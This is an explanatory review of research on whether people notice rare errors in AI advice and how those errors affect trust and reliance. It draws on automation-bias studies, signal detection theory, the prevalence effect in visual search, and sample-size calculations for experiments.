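# Whether People Notice Rare AI Errors, and How Rare Errors Affect Trust

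## What counts as noticing an AI error

Many people now make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Software marks suspicious areas on a medical scan before a doctor reads it, ranks job applications for a recruiter, or answers questions people once asked a colleague. The advice is usually right, but when it is wrong, the person who receives it is often the last one who can catch the error. Researchers want to know how often people notice these errors and how the errors affect their trust in the system.

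Much of the evidence predates modern AI. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and especially from research on automation such as autopilots and alarms. *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, by the psychologist Wickens, traces that research back more than 50 years to aviation accidents such as an Eastern Airlines crash in the Everglades, which Wickens attributes to over-reliance on the autopilot. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. A crew might fail to intervene because it never compares the system's position with another source, because it compares the two and sees nothing wrong, or because it sees the discrepancy and explains it away.

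### From an error to a change in trust

An invented example helps distinguish these failures. An accounts clerk reviews 20 expense claims in a morning. An AI system recommends paying each claim or holding it for breaking company rules, and the clerk can open the receipt with one click. Eighteen of the recommendations are right. The system wrongly recommends paying claim 7, which is for $410 although the receipt shows $140, and holding claim 16, a taxi fare that the rules allow.

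An AI error, or faulty recommendation, is output that is wrong by the standard of the task, which here is the company's rules. The recommendations on claims 7 and 16 are both AI errors. The error rate, or base rate of errors, is the share of recommendations that are faulty, here 10%, and reliability is one minus the error rate, here 90%. The error on claim 7 is an aid miss, because the system failed to flag something that was there, and the error on claim 16 is an aid false alarm, because the system flagged something that was not there. Wickens uses a wider notion of failure that also includes automation that behaves as designed but not as its user expects. The narrower standard works better for a study of noticing, since the experimenter has to know which recommendations are faulty before anyone reacts to them.

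Several things have to happen before either error can change what the clerk thinks of the system, and any of them can fail.

| Step | How it can fail | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|---|
| The error occurs | The system gets all 20 claims right | No faulty recommendation in the log |
| The clerk meets it | She stops after claim 15 | A faulty recommendation on claim 16, and no decision |
| She looks at the relevant information | She pays claim 7 without opening the receipt | Payment, no click on the receipt |
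| She recognises the fault | She opens the receipt and reads 140 as 410 | Payment after a click |
| She blames the system | She releases the taxi fare but thinks she entered it under the wrong heading | A correct override, trust rating unchanged |
| She trusts the system less | She blames the system but expected a slip now and then | A correct override, trust rating unchanged |
| She relies on it less | She trusts it less but has 40 more claims to clear before lunch | A lower rating, the same rate of acceptance |

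Noticing, or detection, means that the clerk recognises that a particular recommendation is faulty, whether or not she acts on it. Checking, or verification, means looking at information that could show whether the recommendation is right. She can check without noticing, as with the misread receipt. How easily checking leads to noticing depends on the error's visibility, or salience, which is how easily she can recognise it from what she sees and knows. The fault in claim 7 is obvious, but only once she opens the receipt. The fault in claim 16 is on the screen all along, but she can recognise it only if she knows the taxi rule.

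A clerk misses an error when she does not notice that a recommendation is faulty, and she makes a commission error when she acts on a faulty recommendation. The two usually happen together, but a clerk who sees the discrepancy in claim 7 and pays anyway, because her manager wants the queue empty, has made a commission error without missing the error. Automation researchers also use the term "omission error" for a person's failure to act because the system raised no alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, which Wickens describes as doing what the automation advises without looking at the data behind it. The review reports the bias in both novices and experts.

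Different failures in the sequence can leave the same record, which makes them hard for an experimenter to tell apart. If the record shows only that the clerk paid claim 7, she may not have looked, may have looked and misread, or may have noticed the error and paid anyway. The experimenter can tell from a log of clicks whether she looked, but has to ask her whether she misread the claim or noticed the error. A clerk can also hold claim 7 without noticing the error, if she holds every claim from the salesman who submitted it.

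*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice and found that the traditional scoring measures whether people end up following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, but not whether they identified the error. In 20 of the experiments, participants decided alone before they saw the advice, which at least shows whether it changed their decision. Even then, a person who starts with the right answer and keeps it after seeing wrong advice may have found the fault in the advice, or may simply prefer her own judgement.

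Asking people directly whether they see an error also produces false alarms. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a single moral judgement by an AI model with its written reasoning, which in some versions contained a planted error. When asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, 15.5% of the people who had read sound reasoning said that it did. At that rate, the clerk would flag nearly three of her 18 correct recommendations, more than the number of real errors in the pile. A flag therefore counts as noticing only if it falls on a faulty recommendation, and preferably on the actual fault. Signal detection theory, a standard method in perception research, separates people's ability to detect errors from their general readiness to report them.

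Experimenters measure blame less than any other step. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each decision. Those whose chatbot was never right noticed that it was often wrong, but they could not say why. On seven-point scales, they rated the idea that it had made mistakes 5.7 and the idea that somebody had instructed it to mislead them 5.9. Which explanation they believe matters in practice, because an instruction to mislead is a reason for care with all questions, not only those similar to the ones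 the chatbot got wrong. Jones and colleagues did not ask whether students blamed themselves for going along with it.

Unnoticed errors seem to have little effect on trust. In the study by Park and colleagues, people who read flawed reasoning and flagged an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed the error averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 among people who read reasoning without errors. This comparison is not a clean experiment, because researchers can't assign people to notice errors. Some participants may have flagged errors because they already distrusted AI. Everyone also answered the question about errors before the one about trust, which may have affected their ratings.

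### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting, changing or rejecting the agent's advice or, in some experiments, paying for it.

Researchers don't all use the same terms. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls the behaviour "dependence". She uses "reliance" for agreeing with a system that signals nothing wrong and "compliance" for agreeing with an alert. The distinction is useful when a system's misses and false alarms have different effects. In the research Patton reviews, misses make people less willing to accept the all-clear, and false alarms make them slower to respond to alerts,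 if they respond at all. A clerk who has caught the error in claim 7 has reason to check the next "pay" more carefully, but much less reason to doubt the next "hold".

Raees and Papangelis, following the literature, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The corresponding terms for attitudes are overtrust, when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust, when trust falls short of it. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and the system's capabilities. When errors are rare, a person can score well without distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice at all. If the clerk accepts all 20 recommendations unread, she gets 18 claims right and over-relies on the other two, so her 90% accuracy is simply the system's accuracy.

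The evidence is against using trust ratings as a stand-in for behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. A lower rating after an error is therefore weak evidence that the clerk will start opening receipts.

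People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it, mostly for mundane reasons. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and lack of time among the factors that come between trust and reliance. Wickens adds that people ignore automation they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves, and use automation they distrust when their employer requires it. Task difficulty can lower trust and increase reliance at the same time. As *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out, a system tends to err more on harder tasks, and its errors may then become obvious enough to lower trust, but the person may rely on it more because they also find the task hard.

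People can suspect that a system makes errors and still follow it. Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment without outcome feedback. Students rated how often the chatbot said incorrect things at 4.0 out of 7 if it had always been wrong, and 3.0 if it had always been right. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against the student's own answer. Students switched to its answer 89% of the time if it had always been wrong and 90% if it had always been right. They had felt unsure about that question, which made them easy to sway. But in a further experiment, where students had answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence, the chatbot's record again made no significant difference without feedback. These chatbots were wrong always, half the time or never, so the results do not measure how people respond to one error in ten, but they make it hard to assume that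 people will notice a much weaker pattern of errors unaided.

### Fewer errors, fewer chances to learn

As the system improves, the clerk encounters fewer errors. At an error rate of 10%, she gets two faulty recommendations in a typical morning of 20 claims. At 1% she gets about one a week, and at 0.1% about one every fifty working days. She learns only from the errors she notices. If the rate is 10% and she catches the error on claim 16 but misses the one on claim 7, the system will seem to her to have erred 5% of the time that morning, half the true rate.

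She also has less reason to look. Suppose opening a receipt takes 30 seconds and every error shows up on one. At an error rate of 10%, she spends about five minutes checking for each error she finds, and at 0.1% she spends more than eight hours. So checking less as the system improves is partly a sensible use of time. It becomes complacency only when she checks less than the task requires, which depends on how much harm a missed error does.

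Trust and checking also affect each other. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing even when occasional faults occur. In driving, the two are hard to separate. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated cars, treats reduced monitoring of the driving task as one form of reliance.

Outcome feedback could break the loop, but Jones and colleagues give several reasons why it is often missing outside the laboratory. People tend to ask AI systems about things they do not know, so mistakes are hard for them to spot. The results of financial or career advice may not be clear until long afterwards, and a business can fail for many reasons besides the advice. Some questions never get a settled answer. The clerk might hear about claim 7 from an auditor the following spring, or might never hear about it.

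Wickens distinguishes ordinary imperfect automation from what he calls black swans, a term he takes from the writer Nassim Taleb. Users of ordinary imperfect automation do encounter errors and can in principle adjust to them, though they often adjust badly. Black swans are failures so rare that users do not consider that they will happen, at least to themselves. He puts their frequency at about 0.1% in the population and at "never" for the typical individual user. If the expense system made one error in 100,000 recommendations, a company with 1,000 such clerks would have an error every five working days, but a single clerk would wait about 20 years for one.

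The first failure a person meets may also be harder to notice than later ones. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled results from 25 flight simulator studies in which pilots faced unexpected events such as a blocked runway or a warning light. They distinguish noticing an event from diagnosing it and responding to it, and stress that people may not notice it at all. Pilots missed 48% of events when nothing had gone wrong before, and 29% of those that followed an earlier failure. The figures were 50% and 23% for events outside the cockpit window, but 41% in both cases for events on the instruments. The studies of first failures also more often used a display that draws the eyes down into the cockpit, which probably inflates the gap for events outside. None of the studies concerned advice from an AI system.

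If the result carries over, the clerk's two errors are not equivalent. She sees claim 7 after six correct recommendations, when she may have no reason to think that the system makes mistakes. If she catches that error, she will already know that the system can be wrong when she gets to claim 16.

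## Setting the error rate, the number of recommendations and the sample size

The clerk in the example met two errors in her 20 claims, which is the average for a system with an error rate of 10%. If errors fall at random, 12% of clerks meet none in 20 claims, 27% meet one, 29% meet two and 32% meet three or more. In a session of 10 claims, 35% meet none. If an experimenter compares trust in this system with trust in a perfect one, some of the clerks using this system will therefore have seen no errors, just like those using the perfect one.

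### How many people meet an error

If p is the error rate and n is the number of recommendations, the chance that none of them is wrong is (1 − p)^n. If a person notices each error with probability d, the chance that she notices none is (1 − pd)^n. With a 10% error rate and 20 recommendations, a person who notices half the errors has a 36% chance of noticing none, the same as a person who notices every error when the error rate is 5%.

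The last column of the table gives the number of recommendations after which 95% of people will have noticed at least one error. Solving the formula for this number gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd), which is rounded up.

| Error rate | Meet no error in 10 | Meet no error in 20 | Notice no error in 20, if they notice half | Recommendations before 95% notice one, if they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
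| 1% | 90% | 82% | 90% | 598 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 60% | 119 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 36% | 59 |
| 30% | 3% | under 0.1% | 4% | 19 |

These figures assume that errors are independent of each other and that everyone is equally good at noticing them, but neither is likely to be exactly true. A system that misreads one hotel's receipts will probably misread all of them, so some clerks will see several errors and more clerks will see none than if errors were independent. And if half the clerks notice every error while the other half notice none, clerks still notice half of all errors on average, but the share who notice none in 20 claims at a 10% error rate rises from 36% to 56%.

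### How often deployed tools err

Many experiments avoid the problem by using a system that errs so often that almost every participant encounters an error. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants worked through 30 problems with an AI assistant that was right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in another, so each participant encountered about nine errors in the first version or eleven in the second.

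Some widely used tools err much less. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the AI company Oumi of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google said that the study had "serious holes". The questions are also not a sample of what people ordinarily search for, so the error rate in daily use could be higher or lower than 9%. The Decoder adds that in the February test the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% in October, so a user who follows the links will often be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

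AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the record, seem to have lower error rates per item. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that also used video on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 2%. Of these errors, 36 were incorrect entries, including nine wrong dates of birth, and ten were omissions. One record listed a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

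An error rate means little without its unit. If each entry an AI scribe writes has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of forms with 20 entries will contain at least one error, so the scribe is 98% reliable per entry but only about 67% reliable per form. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Beyond human ears* (2025), a commentary on the risks of scribes, notes that studies reporting fabrication rates of 1–3% differ in whether they count only factual inaccuracies or also omissions and inconsistencies.

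A measured error rate also depends on who counts the errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for errors. When users do the evaluating, the rate leaves out the errors they miss, so an experimenter who copies it will set the rate too low.

At a 2% error rate, two thirds of participants would encounter no errors in 20 recommendations. The experimenter can raise the rate, but people may search differently when errors are common, and results at 30% may not apply at 2%. Alternatively, she can keep the rate low and ensure that every participant encounters at least one error.

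### Placing the errors

Random errors are closest to real use, but they make the groups harder to compare. If one person is picked at random from a group with a 5% error rate and another from a group with a 10% rate, there is a 39% chance that the first will have met at least as many errors as the second after 20 recommendations. Giving everyone in a group the same number of errors removes this overlap. It also reduces the number of people who notice no errors. If people notice each error with probability one half, 25% of those who meet exactly two errors in 20 recommendations will notice neither, compared with 36% who will notice none when errors occur at random at a 10% rate.

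With a fixed count of errors, experimenters can't vary the error rate, the number of errors and the length of the session independently. Raising the rate from one error in ten to three in ten also triples the number of errors and shortens the runs of correct advice between them. To lower the rate but keep the same number of errors, an experimenter has to lengthen the session, which adds practice and fatigue. Participants may also work out the count. Someone who has found exactly one error in each of three blocks has good reason to stop looking after finding one in the fourth.

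If the error always comes at the same position, everyone sees the same number of correct recommendations before it and the same number of recommendations after it. But the experimenter then cannot tell whether people missed the error because of its position or because that particular claim was hard. Position can also be confounded with difficulty when tasks are ordered by difficulty. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed people one, three or five errors in ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and the diagrams came roughly in order of difficulty, so a single error came at or near one end of the sequence. The researchers reversed the order for some participants, which balanced early errors against late ones but never put a single error in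 the middle.

Varying the position of the error solves that problem, but if everyone rates their trust at the end, some will do so straight after the error and others after a dozen correct recommendations. The delay may matter a good deal. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found a pattern in people's repeated choices. Just after a rare event, people act as if it had become less likely, most strongly about three trials later. Their sensitivity to it then rises to a peak 12 to 15 trials after the event. If people respond to AI errors in the same way, which is untested here, reliance measured three recommendations after an error could show the opposite effect from reliance measured 15 after it. A reasonable design uses a few planned positions for the error, rotates which claims are faulty, and measures everyone's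 trust the same number of recommendations after the error, with a control group that answers at the same points.

Practice trials add to a participant's experience of the AI even if the experimenter leaves them out of the analysis. If ten correct practice recommendations are followed by 20 with two errors, the participant experiences an error rate of 6.7%, not 10%, and a longer run of correct advice before the first error. If practice includes an error, participants learn what an error looks like, and the first error in the main task is no longer the first they have encountered. In the flight simulator studies that Wickens, Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed fewer events after an earlier failure, so including an error in practice could by itself change how many errors participants notice.

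Telling participants the error rate gives them a common starting point. It may also prompt them to look for errors, and a person who expects two in 20 may check less carefully after finding two. Participants who aren't told the rate start from their existing beliefs about AI, which adds variation between them but is closer to ordinary use. Google, for instance, warns under its AI answers that they "may include mistakes" but gives no rate. Anthis and colleagues had participants predict whether each diagram would succeed and afterwards showed them a summary that included the percentage of errors. This design suits a study of how people respond to errors they know about, but it can't measure how many they would have noticed by themselves.

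### How missed errors shrink an effect

Suppose that noticing an error lowers trust by 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread) and that missing one leaves trust unchanged. An experimenter compares a group whose AI makes errors with a group whose AI makes none. If everyone in the first group notices an error, she needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). If only 40% notice one, trust falls by an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations, and she needs about 390 people per group.

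The general formula is

people per group ≈ 15.7 / (q × δ)²

where q is the share of people who notice an error and δ is the fall in trust among them. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Because the formula squares q, halving the share who notice quadruples the sample.

The exposure formula gives q when errors occur at random. With 20 recommendations and participants who notice half the errors they encounter, the study needs about 150 people per group at an error rate of 10%, 400 at 5% and 6,900 at 1%. Few laboratories could run a study with 6,900 people per group. Lengthening the session or making the error more visible would usually cost less than recruiting more participants.

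These sample sizes are illustrations, and none of the inputs comes from a particular experiment. The calculations assume that the two groups are the same size, that nobody drops out, and that trust falls by the same amount on average whether a person notices one error or several. They also assume that trust has not recovered by the time people rate it, and that ratings are equally spread out in both groups. The last assumption is slightly wrong even within the example, because mixing people whose trust fell with people whose trust did not widens the spread. Correcting for this raises the sample size of 390 to a little over 400.

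False alarms could weaken the study further. Suppose that 15% of people in each group wrongly believe they have seen an error, and that they lose as much trust as people who notice a real one. Trust then falls for 15% of the control group and 49% of the error group. The difference in average trust between the groups shrinks to 0.17 standard deviations, so the study needs about 540 people per group.

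Leaving out the participants who missed the error can bias the comparison, because people who notice errors may be more careful or more suspicious to begin with, and the control group contains both kinds of people. A safer way to estimate the effect of noticing is to compare the full groups and divide the difference by the share who noticed, which gives back 0.5 in the example. This works only if missed errors leave trust unchanged, and it adds no power. Adjusting for a trust rating taken at the start can reduce the required sample, by roughly half if that rating correlates at 0.7 with the final one, but asking about trust so early may make participants more wary.

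The diluted figure may be the relevant one for deciding whether to deploy a system, because it covers all users, including those who miss errors.

Errors can have a small effect even when every participant is told about them. Anthis and colleagues planned their study of 577 people to have more than 80% power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or about five cents in what people would pay to use the tool. Every participant saw a summary of the errors, but two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents.

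### Learning the error rate from experience

Even a person who notices every error has to estimate the system's error rate from a handful of cases. Psychologists have used gambles to study this kind of learning. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave students pairs of options, such as a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample the results of each as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

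The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. It was taken by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who learned by sampling. The clerk faces a similar choice. She can make a small, certain effort by opening every receipt, or accept the advice without opening them and occasionally suffer a much larger loss.

The students sampled very little, which explains much of this result. They pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total. Among the 25 who faced this choice after sampling, 12 had drawn the large loss less often than its true odds implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times, with a 10% chance of a rare event on each draw. On average they see the event twice, which matches its true rate, but more people see it too rarely (392 see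 it once or never) than too often (323 see it three times or more).

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, attribute the underweighting of rare events almost entirely to sampling error, meaning that people have not met the event often enough. The other two explanations they consider are that people misjudge how often they met the event, or that they judge correctly but still give it too little weight when they choose. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies that each student had actually seen, most of the apparent underweighting disappeared. In a replication with 46 students, the median correlation between judged and experienced probabilities was 0.97, which leaves little room for misjudgement.

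In *Are Probabilities Overweighted or Underweighted When Rare Outcomes Are Experienced (Rarely)?*, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) made sure that people's samples matched the true odds. People still chose as if rare events were less likely than they were. They also judged the frequencies accurately, so neither sampling error nor misjudgement could explain their choices.

The largest review supports a mixture of causes. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed about 45,000 choices by 4,400 people who had learned by sampling. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they had missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. The choices of people who read the odds and people who sampled them differed by about 20 percentage points when one option was certain, but by almost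 nothing on one of the two measures when both were risky. Reliance on small samples was the largest cause of the difference. Yet in experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, an average difference of 14.8 points remained, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. That average does not isolate the effect of weighting, because some of the experiments only reduced the error and others changed how people sampled.

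Researchers do not even agree on whether people who learn from experience give rare events too much weight or too little. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes of the gap in one experiment. Only one, the under-representation of rare events in people's samples, produced a significant difference by itself. In the model they fitted to the choices, people generally gave rare events too much weight, even after sampling. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, explain how both patterns can occur together. People may give too much weight to a rare event they have seen, while the group as a whole appears to neglect it because many have seen it too seldom or never. Heilprin, in *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap*, a talk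 from September 2026, proposes that people recall a few outcomes and pick the option that did better in them. Depending on the options, this can look like giving rare events too much weight, too little, or neither.

None of these experiments involved AI advice. The effect of small samples should apply to AI advice too, because it follows from arithmetic, but the weighting result is too unsettled to use in a prediction. If Tiede and colleagues are right, users of a rarely wrong system might divide into a large group who act as if it never errs and a small group who have caught an error and overreact, and an average trust rating would not show this split.

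A clerk can also miss an error in AI advice, whereas a student who pressed a button in the gambles always saw the result. An experimenter who wants to separate the causes therefore has to record how many errors each person met and how many she noticed, ask how often she thinks the system is wrong, and observe how often she checks it. If the experimenter set the error rate at 10% and a clerk noticed only one of the two errors she met, her estimate of 5% accurately reflects what she saw. Models of how her trust changes with each recommendation would be inaccurate if they used 10% as the error rate she experienced.

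## Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

The sample-size calculations assumed that people notice the same share of errors whether errors are common or rare. But in experiments where people search images for a target, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If it applies to AI errors, people catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves. Some of this decline would be reasonable, because a person who expects few errors should want stronger evidence before calling a recommendation wrong. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how much stronger the evidence should be.

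### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory covers judgements made on imperfect evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives medical tests and criminal verdicts as examples.

The number x represents how wrong a recommendation looks to the clerk. Correct recommendations mostly look fine, but an unusual taxi fare can look suspicious even though the rules allow it. Faulty recommendations mostly look suspicious, but some look ordinary. In the standard model, x follows one bell curve for correct recommendations, centred on 0, and another for faulty ones, centred on d′ ("d-prime"). Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

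The distance d′ is the clerk's sensitivity, or how well she can tell faulty recommendations from correct ones. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and she can only guess. If d′ is 2, an average faulty recommendation looks more suspicious than 98% of correct ones. Her sensitivity is higher when the errors are easier to see and when she knows the rules better.

She also needs a criterion, the value of x above which she says "this is wrong". Flagging a faulty recommendation is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm (hers, not the aid's). If she lowers her criterion, she gets more hits but also more false alarms. She could catch every error by flagging all 20 claims, so her hit rate alone doesn't measure her ability to spot errors.

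### The best criterion

Let p be the error rate, and let L(x) be the height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the correct curve at x. If L(x) = 5, a faulty recommendation is five times as likely as a correct one to produce impression x. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a recommendation producing impression x is faulty are L(x) × p / (1 − p).

Suppose a missed error costs M and a false alarm costs F. Flagging is worthwhile when the odds of a fault, multiplied by M, exceed F. Rearranged, the clerk should flag when

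L(x) > β, where β = (1 − p)/p × F/M

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill with AI, gives a fuller version that also counts the value of correct decisions. It describes over-reliance as using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as using one that is too strict.

For the two bell curves, L(x) = exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β gives the best criterion on the scale of x:

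k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Suppose a clerk has a sensitivity of 2 and both mistakes are equally bad. If half the recommendations are faulty, β is 1 and her best criterion is 1, midway between the curves. If 10% are faulty, β is 9 and her best criterion rises to 2.1. If 1% are faulty, β is 99 and her best criterion is 3.3, so she would not flag an average faulty recommendation, which is at x = 2.

| Error rate | Errors caught, equal costs | Correct ones flagged, equal costs | Errors caught, a miss costs 10 times as much | Correct ones flagged, a miss costs 10 times as much |
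|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 98% | 56% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 85% | 17% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 44% | 1.6% |

Her ability to tell good advice from bad is the same in every row. Suppose she reviews 1,000 recommendations, ten of them faulty, and keeps the midway criterion. She catches about eight errors but wrongly flags 157 correct recommendations. With the best criterion, she catches one error and hardly ever flags a correct recommendation. She then averages 9.5 mistakes, compared with ten if she accepts everything unread. With evidence this weak and errors this rare, checking helps very little unless a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

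If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should catch 44% of errors at an error rate of 1%, close to the 46% she should catch at 10% when the two are equally bad. In general, making misses ten times as bad roughly offsets a tenfold fall in the error rate.

A rational checker therefore misses some errors, and misses a larger share as errors become rarer. But not every miss is rational. The clerk may set her criterion as if a wrong payment and a needless query were equally bad, when the wrong payment is far worse. She may also misjudge the error rate, which is easy to do from a small sample. If she believes the rate is 1% when it is 10%, she will catch 10% of errors instead of 46%. The calculation also assumes her evidence is fixed, but she can often get more. The amount on claim 7 may look only slightly odd, but opening the receipt would almost settle whether it is wrong.

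The relevant error rate can also depend on what the system recommends. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that a person working with an automated classifier should use one criterion when the classifier raises an alert and another when it does not. Suppose the expense system recommended paying 16 of the 20 claims and holding four, with one error in each group. The error rate is then 6% for "pay" and 25% for "hold". With equal costs, the clerk should catch 36% of the wrong payments and 67% of the wrong holds.

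### Experiments with rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools, with no time limit, in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

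Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect also occurs among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without cancer into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

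The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew they were in a study when they read cases in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The researchers could not have raised prevalence to 50% in the clinic without the radiologists noticing, nor could they have run thousands of normal cases in the laboratory.

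False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, not a significant difference. With the standard formulas, the miss and false alarm rates give a sensitivity of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so a change of criterion may not explain the whole difference in misses. These estimates are rough because they pool different readers. They also imply that the radiologists acted in the clinic as if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, and in the laboratory, where no patient was at risk, less than twice as bad. So even a checker who takes misses very seriously can miss 30% of rare targets, and whether that is too many depends on how much worse a miss actually is than a false alarm.

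*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) examined much rarer targets, using data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some of the gap may reflect how hard they were to recognise or how little practice players had with them. The game varied how often each kind of item appeared, not just how often a bag contained anything illegal. Similarly, an AI system could make errors fairly often while any particular kind of error remained very rare.

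The effect does not appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study of radiologists in which prevalence did not change a standard measure of accuracy. That measure reflects how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases, so it can stay constant even when readers change how much evidence they need to call a case diseased, which changes their miss rate.

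### Why rare targets are missed

Suppose the clerk pays claim 7 by mistake. She may have thought that $410 looked slightly odd but let it pass because the system is usually right (a shifted criterion). She may have stopped looking before she reached the receipt (giving up the search early). Or she may have clicked "pay" too quickly and realised her mistake just afterwards (a hasty response). Researchers have proposed each of these as an explanation of the prevalence effect.

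The evidence for a shifted criterion is the strongest. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was much more conservative, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

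An experiment on road hazards illustrates the pattern. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers clips from dashboard cameras, each lasting a third of a second, and asked whether they contained a hazard. The researchers calculated sensitivity and the criterion from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate A:

d′ = z(H) − z(A)

c = −[z(H) + z(A)] / 2

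The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so a higher c means people report a hazard less often.

When hazards fell from 50% of clips to 4%, the drivers' miss rate rose from 18% to 40% and their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The formula for the best criterion implies that an ideal observer with the same sensitivity, for whom misses and false alarms were equally bad, would have missed about half of the hazards at 4%, more than the drivers did. On a real road, where missing a hazard is far worse than braking needlessly, a 40% miss rate would still be far too high.

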